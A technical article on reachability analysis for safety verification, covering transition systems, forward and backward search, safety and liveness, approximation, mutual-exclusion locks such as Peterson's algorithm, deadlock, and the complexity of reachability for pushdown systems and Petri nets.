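# Reachability Analysis in Safety Verification of Software and Neural Networks

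## What reachability analysis asks

Reachability analysis is a method for finding out whether a system that starts in an allowed state can ever reach a given state. It is mainly used in safety verification, where the given state is one that must never occur, such as two programs writing to the same file at once. A successful analysis produces either a sequence of steps that leads to that state or a proof that no such sequence exists. The system can be a program, a communication protocol, a digital circuit or a neural network.

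*Safety Requirements Part III* (Alur and Tinelli, 2020), a set of lecture notes on embedded systems, gives a simple example of a railway bridge that only one train may use at a time. There are two trains, one on the west side and one on the east, and a controller sets a signal at each end of the bridge. Each train is away, waiting or on the bridge, and a waiting train enters when its signal is green. The question is whether both trains can be on the bridge at once.

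The first controller in the notes starts with both signals green. When a train arrives, the controller turns the other train's signal red, and when the train leaves, it turns that signal green again. If both trains arrive together, the east train has priority. This controller fails after five steps, although its rules sound reasonable. Both trains arrive at the same moment, so the west signal turns red and the east train crosses. When the east train leaves, the west signal turns green, and now both signals are green although the west train is still waiting. The west train moves onto the bridge just as the east train comes back. The controller then turns the west signal red, which is too late to stop the west train, and leaves the east signal green, so the east train enters while the west train is on the bridge.

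The controller fails because it keeps no record of which trains are waiting. A repaired version stores this in two extra variables, starts with both signals red, and turns a signal green only if its train is near and the other signal is red. With this controller, the trains never share the bridge. One bad run was enough to show that the first design is unsafe, but proving the second safe requires an argument that covers all of its infinitely many possible runs.

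### States, steps and the reachable set

A state is everything needed to say what the system can do next. For the bridge with its first controller, a state consists of the colours of two signals and the positions of two trains, so there are 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. For a program, it consists of the values of all variables and the current position in the code. A transition system consists of a set S of states, a set I of initial states within S, and a step relation →, where s → t means that the system can go from s to t in one step. The textbook definition in *Model Checking Lecture #2* (Katoen, 2019) also includes names for actions and labels for states, but the basic question does not need them. A state can have several successors, which lets the model leave open whatever the system does not control, such as when a train arrives.

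For any set X of states, Post(X) is the set of states that one step from X can lead to:

Post(X) = { t : s → t for some s in X }

A state is reachable if some run from an initial state ends in it. Alur and Tinelli (2020), in *Safety Requirements Part I*, define this by counting steps: every initial state is reachable in 0 steps, and if s is reachable in k steps and s → t, then t is reachable in k + 1. Writing Rᵢ for the states reachable in at most i steps gives a procedure:

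R₀ = I, Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ ∪ Post(Rᵢ)

Each Rᵢ₊₁ contains Rᵢ. If a round adds nothing, so that Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ, then no step leads out of Rᵢ, and Rᵢ is the whole reachable set R. R is called the least fixed point, meaning the smallest set that contains I and that no step leaves. When S is finite, the procedure must stop, because every round before the last adds at least one new state. When S is infinite, the procedure may run forever, and R is then the union of all the Rᵢ.

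Let R be the set of states the system can reach, and let B be the set of bad states. The system is safe exactly when R and B have no state in common.

Alur and Tinelli's notes give an example of a switch simple enough to analyze by hand. Its state consists of a mode, off or on, and an integer x, and it starts at (off, 0). From off, it can stay off or turn on, with x unchanged. From on, it can either add 1 to x, as long as x is below 10, or turn off and reset x to 0. So R₀ contains only (off, 0), R₁ adds (on, 0), R₂ adds (on, 1), and so on up to R₁₁, which adds (on, 10). The next round adds nothing. Because x can be any integer, there are infinitely many conceivable states, but only twelve are reachable. The switch is safe if the bad condition is "x greater than 10", but unsafe if it is "x equal to 10", in which case the eleven steps to (on, 10) are the counterexample.

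### Searching forward and backward

The procedure above searches forward from I, but we can also search backward from B. Let Pre(X) be the set of states from which one step can lead into X. Starting with B and repeatedly adding Pre of the states collected so far gives every state from which a bad state is reachable. The system is safe exactly when this set contains no initial state. If both searches run to completion, they give the same verdict, but one may take much more work than the other.

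Backward search on the switch finishes in one round when the bad condition is "x greater than 10". No step raises x from 10 to 11, so the only states that lead into B are already in B. Forward search needed twelve rounds to reach the same conclusion. Biere, Artho and Schuppan (2002), in *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking*, note that backward search finishes in one round, however large the system is, whenever the safe condition is an inductive invariant, meaning that it holds at the start and no step can break it. Backward search does worse when the bad state is (on, 10). It still gets back to (off, 0) in eleven rounds, but it also picks up states such as (off, 7), which the switch can never be in.

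Which effect dominates depends on the kind of system. Biere and colleagues report that in practice forward search usually outperforms purely backward search. For real-time systems, whose states include clocks, Møller (2002), in *Efficient Verification Of Timed Systems Using Backward Reachability Analysis*, found that backward search does better because the operations on sets of states are much simpler in that direction. Mitchell (2006), in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, considered systems with an external input. Forward and backward constructions both work for safety analysis when the input is a worst-case disturbance, such as a gust of wind. When the input is chosen to keep the system safe, as when a pilot steers away from danger, only the backward reach tube, the set of states that lead to the target at any time within a period, always gives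 the right answer. Mitchell also found backward constructions more prone to numerical problems.

### Safety and liveness

Some requirements do not have the form "this state must never occur". The standard way of sorting them comes from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, who treat a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of runs, namely the permitted ones. A property P is a safety property if every run that violates it goes wrong at an identifiable point, after which nothing can repair it. In symbols, with σᵢ for the first i states of a run σ:

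if σ is not in P, then for some i, no continuation of σᵢ is in P

Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, calls such a beginning σᵢ a bad prefix. Mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes are never in their critical sections at the same time, is a safety property. So is first-come-first-served, where the bad event is serving a request before an older one.

Because a bad prefix is finite, looking for one is a reachability problem. Often its last state shows what is wrong, as with two trains on the bridge, but sometimes the violation also depends on earlier states. Alur and Tinelli add a fairness rule to the railway under which the east train may use the bridge at most once while the west train waits for a green signal. The state "west waiting, east on the bridge" is the same on the first crossing and on the second, so no set B of railway states expresses the rule. We can express it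 by adding a monitor, a component that observes the system without influencing it. This monitor has states 0 to 3. It moves from 0 to 1 when the west train arrives, goes up by one each time the east train leaves while the west signal is not green, and returns to 0 when that signal turns green. State 3 means that the rule has been broken. The railway and the monitor together form a larger transition system, in which B is every state with the monitor at 3. A monitor that stored the entire run so far would work for any safety property, but an exhaustive search needs one with finite memory.

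Alpern and Schneider turn a finished run into an infinite one by repeating its last state. Some formalisms exclude finished runs instead. Tripakis (2019), in *Formal Verification*, shows that a system that gets stuck after every violation then formally satisfies the requirement, because none of its infinite runs contains a violation. Tripakis advises checking for deadlock, a state with no next step, before anything else. This check is also a search through the reachable states.

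A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every request being served. Alpern and Schneider define liveness properties as those with no bad prefixes, meaning that any finite sequence of steps can be continued in a way that satisfies the property. If the west train has waited for a thousand steps, its signal may still turn green at the next one. Only a complete infinite run, rather than any reachable state, can therefore count as a violation. With a deadline, such as "served within ten steps", the requirement becomes a safety property, because a monitor can count steps and detect the first failure. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, a program is fully correct if it never finishes with a wrong result (safety) and always finishes (liveness).

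In a finite system, liveness can be checked indirectly through reachability. An infinite run through finitely many states must revisit one, so if a liveness property fails, it fails on a run shaped like a lasso, with a path leading into a loop. Biere and colleagues extend the system so that it can save a copy of its current state once, at any moment, and carry a flag for whether the good event has occurred. A bad state is then one that equals the saved copy while the flag is still unset. Their example is a counter that cycles through 0, 1, 2 and 3, with the claim that it eventually shows −1. The extended system saves the 0 at the start and returns to 0 four steps later with the flag unset, which refutes the claim. The extension increases the number of states from |S| to 2 × |S| × (|S| + 1), or from 5 to 60 in this example. *Avoiding the Shoals* describes a newer liveness checker, rlive, that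 uses a sequence of simple reachability checks instead, and reports that this takes less computation in practice than searching directly for loops. The lasso argument doesn't hold for infinite systems, because a run can go on forever without repeating a state.

### What an approximate answer can prove

The exact reachable set is often too large to compute, so many methods compute an approximation instead. An over-approximation contains every reachable state and may include unreachable ones, so if it contains no unsafe state, the system is safe. An under-approximation contains only reachable states but may miss some, so it can show that a system is unsafe if it contains an unsafe state.

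| Set computed | It contains no bad state | It contains a bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reachable set | Safe | Unsafe |
| Over-approximation | Safe | No verdict: the bad state may be unreachable |
| Under-approximation | No verdict: other states may be reachable | Unsafe |

In the switch example, the set of all states with x at most 10 is an over-approximation. It proves that x never exceeds 10. It cannot prove that x is 0 whenever the switch is off, though this is true, because the set includes the unreachable state (off, 7). A tool that reported (off, 7) as a bug would be giving a false alarm. The set R₃, which holds the states reachable in at most three steps, is an under-approximation. It shows that x can equal 2 but does not rule out larger values. Ordinary testing also gives an under-approximation. Every state visited by a test run is reachable, so a bug found there is real, but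 if the tests find no bugs, there may still be some in the states they didn't visit.

A method is sound if its "safe" answers are always correct. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always determines whether the system is safe. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Forward search through a finite system is both sound and complete. A method that computes one over-approximation and stops is sound but incomplete, because it cannot distinguish a false alarm from a bug.

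### Origins in protocol analysis

The method came out of work on communication protocols, the rules by which computers exchange messages. In 1969 Bartlett, Scantlebury and Wilkinson published the alternating bit protocol, which delivers messages without loss or duplication over a line that sometimes loses or corrupts them. The sender attaches one bit to each message, repeats the message until an acknowledgement with the same bit comes back, and then flips the bit for the next message. The three authors described the sender and receiver as finite-state machines, and pointed out a design flaw in a similar protocol published earlier.

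Their paper inspired Bochmann's 1978 paper, which introduced reachability analysis for protocols. A global state consists of each party's state and the messages in transit. The analysis generates all the global states that the parties can reach and looks for standard design errors. One is deadlock, where every party is waiting for a message and none is in transit. Another is unspecified reception, where a message arrives in a state for which the designer specified no response. Sunshine and Hajek built similar analyses in the same period. By 1980 engineers had run automated versions on the X.21 and X.25 network standards and on part of IBM's network architecture, and reported that designers do not usually foresee everything their protocols allow. If the number of messages in transit has no limit, the set of global states can be infinite, so analysts usually stop the search at some threshold.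 This gives them an under-approximation, which they can use to find errors but not to rule them out.

The same terms are now used for neural networks. *BURNS* (2025), which covers systems controlled by a neural network, sorts earlier work into exact, over-approximate and under-approximate analysis, forward and backward. A single network also fits the definition of a transition system. Its state is the latest layer's output and that layer's position, the initial states are the inputs the user wants to cover, and the bad states are the forbidden outputs. Each step applies one layer, so every run has as many steps as the network has layers, and the states reachable at the last step are the outputs the network can produce from those inputs.

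## Searching every state of a faulty lock and a correct one

Mutual exclusion is a good first test for reachability analysis because even a three-line lock can be wrong in a way that is hard to see. Several processes share something that only one of them may use at a time, such as a printer, and the part of each process's code that uses it is called the critical section. The task is to add code around the critical section so that two processes are never in their critical sections at once. Dijkstra published the problem and a solution in 1965 in *Solution of a Problem in Concurrent Programming Control*. Lamport (2021) reports in *Dijkstra Book Chapter on Concurrent Algorithms* that Theodorus Dekker had solved the two-process case in 1959, and that colleagues treated this as a curiosity until Dijkstra began to build an operating system whose processes shared a printer.

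Dijkstra allowed no assumptions about how fast the processes run relative to each other. One process may take a thousand steps while another takes none. In a transition system, this means that any process able to move from a given state may take the next step. A search through all the states therefore covers all the interleavings, which are the possible orders of the steps.

### The search algorithm

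Breadth-first search computes the sets R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on one state at a time. It needs a queue of states to examine and a record of the states already visited.

1. Put every initial state in the queue and mark it as visited, with no parent.
2. If the queue is empty, answer "safe" and stop. Otherwise take the first state s from the queue.
3. If s is bad, follow the parents from s back to an initial state, reverse the list and report it as the counterexample.
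4. Otherwise, find every t with s → t. If t is new, mark it as visited, record s as its parent and put t at the end of the queue. Go back to 2.

TLA+'s *Model-Checking Safety Properties*, a tutorial that builds a small checker in Java, stores the visited states as a map from each state to its parent, so a single data structure both records which states have been visited and lets the checker recover the trace to any of them. The checker takes states off the queue in the order it found them, so it reaches all the states k steps from the start before any that are k + 1 steps away. The first bad state it finds is therefore as close to the start as any other, and its trace is a shortest one. Mycroft (2018), in *Hoare Logic and Model Checking*, calls the parent pointers "breadcrumbs".

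Replacing the queue with a stack gives depth-first search. Baier and Katoen (2008) use this version in *Principles of Model Checking*, where the stack itself holds the counterexample when a bad state appears. Depth-first search visits the same states, but the trace may be longer than necessary. TLC, a checker for TLA+ specifications, uses breadth-first search, and *TLC Model Checker* describes the same queue, visited set and parent links inside it. TLC's developers, Yu, Manolios and Lamport, report in *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* that engineers used it to find errors in the protocol that keeps a Compaq multiprocessor's memory caches consistent.

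### A faulty lock

The simplest idea for a lock is a shared variable that is 0 when the critical section is free and 1 when it is occupied. Each of two processes runs the following loop, where the number is its position in the code:

- **0:** wait until lock = 0, then go to 1.
- **1:** set lock := 1 and go to 2.
- **2:** use the critical section, then set lock := 0 and go to 0.

We can write a state as three digits: the position of process 1, the position of process 2 and the value of the lock. There are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. The search starts at 000, and a state is bad if its first two digits are both 2.

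From 000 either process can pass its test, which gives 100 and 010. From 100, process 1 can set the lock, which leads to 201, or process 2 can pass its own test, which leads to 110, because the lock still reads 0. State 010 also leads to 110, which the search has already visited, and to 021. From 201 the only step is for process 1 to leave, since process 2 has to wait, and this leads back to 000. Continuing in the same way until the queue is empty gives these levels:

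| Steps from the start | New states |
|---|---|
| 0 | 000 |
| 1 | 100, 010 |
| 2 | 201, 110, 021 |
| 3 | 211, 121 |
| 4 | **221** |
| 5 | 020, 200 |
| 6 | 120, 210 |

Thirteen of the 18 states are reachable, and one of them, 221, violates mutual exclusion. A search that stops at the first violation finds only the nine states down to that row. The parent of 221 is 211, whose parent is 110, and so on back to the start, so the counterexample is

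000 → 100 → 110 → 211 → 221

Both processes see that the lock is open before either closes it. Then each sets it to 1, which has no effect the second time, and both go in. The last two rows of the table show what happens next. When one process leaves, it opens the lock while the other is still inside, as in 020.

### Why testing can miss a four-step bug

If each process goes through the lock once, there are 14 possible interleavings, and in 8 of them both processes are in the critical section together. On a real machine these orders are far from equally likely, so the bug appears much less often than 8 times in 14. A process usually runs for a long stretch before the operating system switches to another, and the gap between the test and the assignment lasts only an instruction or so. If a switch occurs once in a million instructions, only about one entry in a million is interrupted inside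 the gap. Even then, nothing goes wrong unless the other process tries to enter before the first one resumes. Running the processes simultaneously on two processors makes an overlap more likely, but it still depends on timing that the tester does not control.

One test of a sequential program shows what the program does on that input, but Norvell (2009) points out in *Concurrent Programming* that this is not true of a concurrent program, which can interleave its steps differently the next time it runs on the same input. Repeating the test cannot replace a search, because the repetitions may all follow the same few orders.

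Gunter (2018), in *CS477 Formal Software Development Methods*, shows the difference on this lock with Spin, a tool that can either simulate a model or search all its states. The slides, mostly taken from a tutorial by Theo Ruys, add a counter of the processes inside the critical section and a monitor process that asserts once that the counter is not 2. In two simulated runs, both processes entered and the assertion did not fail. The exhaustive search found a violation and wrote a 12-step trace. This trace is longer than ours because it includes starting the processes, updating the counter, printing messages and checking the assertion, but the two processes again pass their tests one after the other before either sets the variable. A single assertion is enough in the search because the search tries every moment at which the monitor could run. In a simulation the monitor checks the counter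 at only one moment, so it can miss a violation even in a run that contains one.

Careful readers can also miss such mistakes. In 1966 Harris Hyman published an algorithm for two processes in *Communications of the ACM*. According to *Hyman's Incorrect "Solution" to the Critical Section Problem*, neither the editor nor the referees noticed that it violates mutual exclusion. Its mistake resembles that of the faulty lock. One process sees that the other's flag is down, but the other raises its flag and enters before the first claims its turn.

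### Closing the gap

To fix the lock, we make the test and the assignment a single step, so that a process sets lock := 1 in the same step in which it finds lock = 0. Most processors have an instruction for this, called test-and-set, which writes a new value to memory and returns the old one, with no other access to that memory in between. A process repeats the instruction until it returns 0, which means the process has taken the lock.

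Position 1 now disappears. From 000, either process can enter, which gives 201 or 021. In either state the other process has to wait, and the only possible step leads back to 000. The search stops after one level with three reachable states, none of them bad, so the repaired lock is safe.

The result is the same if the model also distinguishes a process that is waiting from one that has no interest in entering. Baier and Katoen do this for a semaphore, a variable that a process can decrease only when it is above zero, with the test and the decrease done in one step. Two processes with three positions each and a semaphore that is 0 or 1 again give 18 combinations, but only 8 are reachable. Cunha (2017), in *Model Checking*, draws the same 8 states and writes mutual exclusion as the claim that no state with both processes in the critical section is reachable from the start.

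### Peterson's algorithm

Test-and-set needs help from the hardware. In 1981 Gary Peterson published a lock for two processes that uses only ordinary reads and writes. Each process has a flag, which it raises when it wants to enter, and the two share a variable called turn. For process i, with j standing for the other one, the code is:

- **0:** set flagᵢ := 1 and go to 1.
- **1:** set turn := j and go to 2.
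- **2:** wait until flagⱼ = 0 or turn = i, then go to 3.
- **3:** use the critical section, then set flagᵢ := 0 and go to 0.

A process has its flag up exactly when it is at position 1, 2 or 3, so the flags need no digits of their own. A state consists of two positions and the value of turn, which makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations. Starting with both processes at 0 and turn = 1, the search gives:

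| Steps from the start | New states |
|---|---|
| 0 | 001 |
| 1 | 101, 011 |
| 2 | 202, 111, 021 |
| 3 | 302, 212, 121, 031 |
| 4 | 002, 312, 221, 222, 131 |
| 5 | 102, 012, 321, 232 |
| 6 | 112 |

Twenty states are reachable, and none begins with 33. To reach a violation, one process must enter while the other is already at position 3 with its flag up, so turn must hold the number of the process that enters. Only 231 and 322 satisfy this, and neither is reachable. The reachable states 232 and 321 differ from them only in turn, which holds the number of the process already inside. This is because the process that arrived second was the last to write to turn, and it wrote the other's number.

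The order of the first two lines matters. Suppose each process sets turn before raising its flag. Process 1 sets turn := 2 and pauses. Process 2 sets turn := 1, raises its flag, reads that flag₁ is still down, and enters. Process 1 then raises its flag, reads that turn = 1, and enters as well. This takes six steps, three for each process. Someone reading the code could easily think the two versions are equivalent.

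Norvell checks a more detailed model of the correct version, in which a process reads the other's flag in one step and turn in the next. Each process has seven possible positions, and the two flags and turn are stored separately with two possible values each, which gives 7 × 7 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 392 combinations. At least three quarters of these are unreachable because each process's position determines its flag. The full search again finds no state with both processes in the critical section.

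### Deadlock

A lock that never lets any process in still satisfies mutual exclusion, so the search should also look for states in which the system is stuck. *Going Beyond Assertions*, a chapter of course notes, illustrates this with a lock that has no turn variable. Each process raises its flag, waits until the other's flag is down, uses the critical section and lowers its flag. Lamport explains why this guarantees mutual exclusion. Whichever process raised its flag last must have checked the other's flag afterwards, and would have found that flag up if the other process was still in the critical section.

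With three positions and a flag for each process, there are 6 × 6 = 36 combinations. Because the position again determines the flag, we can write a state as two digits, where 0 means not interested, 1 means waiting and 2 means in the critical section. The search finds eight states:

00, 10, 01, 20, 11, 02, 21, 12

State 22 is unreachable, so mutual exclusion holds. But state 11 has no successor, because both flags are up and each process is waiting for the other to lower its flag. The lock reaches this state in two steps if each process raises its flag before the other checks it.

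To find a deadlock, the search algorithm needs one extra line that reports any state that leaves the queue and has no successors. A program that has finished its work also has no next step, so Baier and Katoen count a state as a deadlock only if the whole system has stopped while at least one component could still continue on its own. Spin reports an "invalid end state" when nothing can move and some process has not reached its end. In Gunter's slides, one simulated run of the two-flag lock finished normally and another got stuck. The search found the deadlock and printed the steps that lead to it. *SPIN VERIFICATION EXAMPLES AND EXERCISES* warns that such a report does not always mean a real deadlock. For instance, a server that is waiting for its next request may be working as intended.

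Several changes would remove the deadlock in state 11. In one that Lamport describes, the process with the higher number lowers its flag when it sees the other's, waits, and then starts again. This fix leaves a liveness problem, because the lower-numbered process can keep entering while the other waits forever. Peterson's turn variable avoids both problems. Each of the 20 states in its table has a successor, and a process that returns sets turn in the other's favour, so it cannot repeatedly overtake a waiting process.

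### What counts as one step

The faulty lock and its repair differ only in whether the test and the assignment are one step or two. Whoever builds the model chooses between these, and the verdict can be wrong if that choice doesn't match the real system. Suppose the code tests the lock and sets it with two separate instructions, but someone models them as one step. The search then finds three states and returns "safe". That result is correct for the model, but the code still has the four-step bug.

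Even a single line of a program may take more than one step. In Lamport's example, two processes execute x := x + 1 at about the same time. If each execution were a single step, together they would always add 2. On most machines, however, each process fetches x, adds 1 and stores the result. The two processes' steps can interleave in 20 ways. Only the two in which one process finishes before the other begins give the right total; in the other 18, one of the additions is lost. In Spin's modelling language every statement is one step, so a model that copies such a line word for word cannot show the error.

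Steps that are too small add states, and if the hardware performs an operation in one go, splitting it can produce interleavings that never happen and so raise false alarms. Spin lets the user group statements into one atomic step, but if a statement in the middle of the group has to wait, other processes may run in the meantime. Gunter's slides use the search to check for this. The model sets an extra variable to 1 after the first statement of each group and back to 0 at the end, and a monitor asserts that it is always 0. If the assertion fails, some group was interrupted.

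Dijkstra got the size of the steps wrong at least once. His 1974 paper describes a ring of processes that pass a token around and must return to having exactly one token after any fault. Each of the N + 1 processes holds a number from 0 to K − 1, compares it with its left neighbour's number and updates it when it has the token. Lamport reports that K ≥ N is enough if comparing and updating are one step, while the argument for two separate steps needs K > N. In his first proof, Dijkstra claimed that K ≥ N was enough in both cases, and Carel Scholten pointed out the error. In a third version, a process reads its neighbour's number only once and keeps a copy. Lamport mentions that a model checker shows this version failing with N = 3 and K = 4.

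A year later Dijkstra, Lamport and three colleagues co-authored a proof of a garbage collector, an algorithm that frees unused memory while the main program is running. The main program marks an object as in use and then, in a second step, stores a pointer to it. If it pauses between the two steps, the collector can complete a whole round, clear the mark and start again. The main program then stores the pointer too late for the collector to notice, and the collector frees an object that the program still needs. All five authors had accepted the proof, but another reader, M. Woodger, found the mistake. Like the faulty lock, the algorithm fails only when one process pauses between two particular steps.

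*The Mutual Exclusion Problem Part I*, an earlier paper by Lamport, raises a more basic objection to atomic steps. If two operations affect each other, making them atomic means ensuring that they never overlap, which is already mutual exclusion. An algorithm built from atomic operations therefore relies on a solution to the same problem at a lower level. This is clear for the test-and-set lock, since the processor's designers had to make the instruction indivisible. Peterson's algorithm needs a weaker assumption, but our model still treats each read and write as a single event. The search is still useful as long as the layer below provides the atomic steps that the model assumes.

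### The environment and the code

A model also has to include whatever surrounds the system. For a lock, this means the scheduler and the processes' own decisions about when to enter. Dijkstra required that a process be allowed to stop permanently outside its critical section. This rules out a tempting design in which process i enters when a single variable turn equals i, then hands the turn over. If the model makes both processes keep returning, the search finds neither a violation nor a deadlock. If the model lets process 1 stop, the search reaches a state in which process 1 has stopped, turn is 1 and process 2 waits forever.

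The model can leave open whatever else the system does not control, like the arrival of the trains at the bridge. *Model Checking* (2023), a set of lecture slides, does this for a circuit's input by placing no constraint on its next value. For the alternating bit protocol, the environment is the line between sender and receiver. Gunter's slides begin with a model in which the line is perfect, then add a process that removes messages from it. Without that process, the parts of the protocol that deal with lost messages never run, and any bug in them is unreachable in the model. A real timer might also fire too early, while an acknowledgement is still on its way, but Spin's built-in timeout never does, because it fires only when no other process can move. To include early timeouts, the user replaces it with a step that is always possible.

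If the model allows the environment to do too much, the search may also report a violation that depends on behaviour the real environment never shows. *Using SPIN*, the tool's manual, notes that users can verify the same model under different assumptions about its environment. A verdict of "safe" holds only under the assumptions used to reach it, so anyone who relies on the verdict needs to know them.

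Even a correct model can differ from the program that runs. If a programmer swaps the first two lines of Peterson's algorithm while copying it, searching the 32-state model will not reveal the mistake. The compiler and the processor can have the same effect on correctly copied code, since both may reorder memory accesses. Plain Peterson fails on most modern machines for this reason. The search is also practical only for small models, because the time and memory it needs grow with the number of reachable states. That number was 20 here but can grow exponentially with the number of processes.

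## How hard the question is, and how to search very large state spaces

Most systems have far more reachable states than the locks above, and some have infinitely many. The kind of system and the way it is described determine how much work it takes to decide reachability, and whether any algorithm can.

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input in the worst case. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with polynomial memory, EXPTIME those solvable in exponential time, and EXPSPACE those solvable with exponential memory. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer on every input.

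| System | Cost of reachability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finite graph, listed in full | Linear | The search handles each state and step once |
| Finite system, written as a program | PSPACE-complete | n bits of memory give up to 2ⁿ states |
| One recursive program, data values listed | Polynomial | A small automaton can describe infinitely many stacks |
| One recursive program with Boolean variables | EXPTIME-complete | Listing the data values makes the program exponentially larger |
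| Two recursive threads that synchronise | Undecidable | Two stacks can act as a Turing machine's tape |
| Petri net, exact target | Ackermann-complete | The net can simulate enormous counters |
| Petri net, "at least" target | EXPSPACE-complete | Some run of at most double-exponential length is enough |
| Finite control with clocks | PSPACE-complete | Finitely many groups of clock values are enough |
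| Most hybrid automata | Undecidable | A continuous variable can store an unbounded counter |
| Program with unlimited memory | Undecidable | The answer would solve the halting problem |

### Finite systems

The search in the previous section takes time linear in the size of the graph, but a verifier's input is a program, which can be much smaller than its graph. *A Parametric Analysis of the State-Explosion Problem in Model Checking* (Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen, 2005) measures this difference in size for a system built from k components. The length of the description is the sum of the component sizes, while the number of states can be their product. Ten components with ten states each take about a page to write down and have 10¹⁰ combined states.

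An algorithm can avoid storing all these states. To find out whether t is reachable from s in at most 2ᵏ steps, it tries every state m as a midpoint and checks whether m is reachable from s, and t from m, in at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps each. With n bits of state, no shortest run has more than 2ⁿ steps, so the recursion is about n levels deep and the algorithm needs only about n² bits of memory. This puts the problem in PSPACE. The problem is also PSPACE-complete, because a program with n bits can simulate any computation that fits in n bits. The midpoint method is far too slow to use because it computes the same answers repeatedly. Practical tools instead store the states they visit, so they can run out of memory.

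Demri and colleagues also asked whether the difficulty comes only from the number of components, k. If it did, there might be an algorithm that takes time f(k) × nᶜ, where n is the length of the description and the exponent c does not depend on k. They found strong evidence against such an algorithm for every problem they studied, including plain reachability.

### Programs with unlimited memory

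Suppose a verifier could take any program, with no limit on its memory, and always determine correctly whether it reaches a marked line. We could then use the verifier to decide whether a program P halts on an input x:

1. Write a program Q that runs P on x and then goes to one more line, marked as bad.
2. Ask the verifier whether Q reaches the marked line.
3. If it does, P halts on x. If it does not, P runs forever.

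But Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine whether an arbitrary program halts. If one could, we could write a program D that reads a program's text, determines whether that program halts when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, D would halt exactly if it did not halt, which is a contradiction, so the verifier cannot exist.

Forward search can reach every reachable state, so it finds every bug if it runs for long enough, but no algorithm can recognise every safe program. A real computer has finite memory, so the question is decidable for it in principle. However, one gigabyte of memory holds about 8.6 billion bits, which gives 2 to the power of 8.6 billion possible states, and no search can cover that many.

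### Recursion

A recursive program can have infinitely many states even if each variable has only a few possible values, because the call stack, which records unfinished procedure calls, can grow without limit. The standard model is a pushdown system, which has a stack and a finite set of control locations. Each step depends only on the current location and the top symbol of the stack, and replaces that symbol with zero or more symbols.

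Ordinary backward search may never finish on a pushdown system. *Reachability Analysis of Pushdown Automata* (Bouajjani, Esparza and Maler, 1997) gives an example with one location, one stack symbol γ and one rule, which removes the top γ. If the target is the empty stack, the first round of the search adds the stack γ, the second adds γγ, and every later round adds a stack one γ longer.

They describe the whole set of stacks with a finite automaton, a small graph that reads a stack from top to bottom and accepts or rejects it. The automaton has one start state for each control location. Suppose a rule replaces γ at location p with the string w at location p′. If the automaton can read w from the start state of p′ and end in some state q, the algorithm adds an edge labelled γ from the start state of p to q. In the example, the automaton for the empty stack has a single state, which is both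 the start state and an accepting state. The rule replaces γ with nothing, so the algorithm adds an edge labelled γ from this state to itself. The automaton now accepts stacks of every height, and there are no more edges to add. The algorithm always stops, because it never adds states and there are only polynomially many possible edges.

The polynomial bound assumes that the description lists every combination of data values. Godefroid and Yannakakis, in *Analysis of Boolean Programs*, note that m Boolean variables can make this list 2ᵐ times as long as the program, and prove that reachability for recursive programs with such variables is EXPTIME-complete. Without recursion, the problem is only PSPACE-complete, with or without procedures.

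With a second stack, the problem becomes undecidable, because two stacks can simulate a Turing machine's tape. One stack holds the tape to the left of the machine's current position, the other holds the rest, and the machine moves along the tape by transferring a symbol from one stack to the other. Two recursive threads can do this by passing symbols through a shared variable, so an algorithm that decided reachability for them would also decide whether a Turing machine halts. Ramalingam (2000), in *Context-sensitive synchronization-sensitive analysis is undecidable*, proved that exact analysis is impossible for recursive threads that synchronise. Baumann, Ganardi and colleagues (2023), in *Context-Bounded Analysis of Concurrent Programs*, get the same result from the undecidable problem of whether two pushdown automata accept a common word. Limiting how often the threads take turns makes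 the question decidable again, but the search then covers only part of the behaviour.

### Petri nets

A Petri net models systems with no limit on the number of threads or messages. It consists of places that hold tokens, and each step removes tokens from some places and adds tokens to others. A state is the number of tokens in each place. For a lock with any number of processes, one place could count the waiting processes and another those in the critical section. Vector addition systems are an equivalent model, in which a state is a list of counters that can never go below zero.

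The reachability question has two versions. Coverability is whether the net can reach a state with at least a given number of tokens in each place, and exact reachability is whether it can reach a state with exactly a given number in each place, such as none anywhere. Checking mutual exclusion is a coverability question, because the bad states are those with two or more tokens in the critical section. Baumann and colleagues note that reachability for threads without recursion also reduces to coverability, even if the threads can start new threads.

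Coverability is EXPSPACE-complete. Lipton proved in 1976 that it needs exponential memory, and Rackoff gave a matching algorithm two years later. Rackoff showed that, for a net with d places and total size n, if any run covers the target, some run does so in at most n^(2^(O(d log d))) steps. An algorithm can guess this run one step at a time while storing only the current state and a step count. The count can be double-exponential, so storing it takes exponentially many bits. *Coverability in VASS Revisited* (2023) improved Rackoff's bound, and *A Note on the Parameterised Complexity of Coverability in Vector Addition* (2025) gives the best possible form, n^(2^(O(d))).

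Exact reachability is much harder. Mayr proved in 1981 that it is decidable, and Leroux and Schmitz showed in 2019 that it can be solved in Ackermann time. In 2021, *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (Czerwiński and Orlikowski) and independent work by Leroux proved that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. To define the Ackermann function, let F₁(n) = 2n, and let each later function apply the previous one n times, starting from 1. Then F₂(n) = 2ⁿ, and F₃(n) is a tower of n twos, each the exponent of the one below. The Ackermann function is Fₙ(n). Its first three values are 2, 4 and 16, and the fourth is a tower of 65,536 twos.

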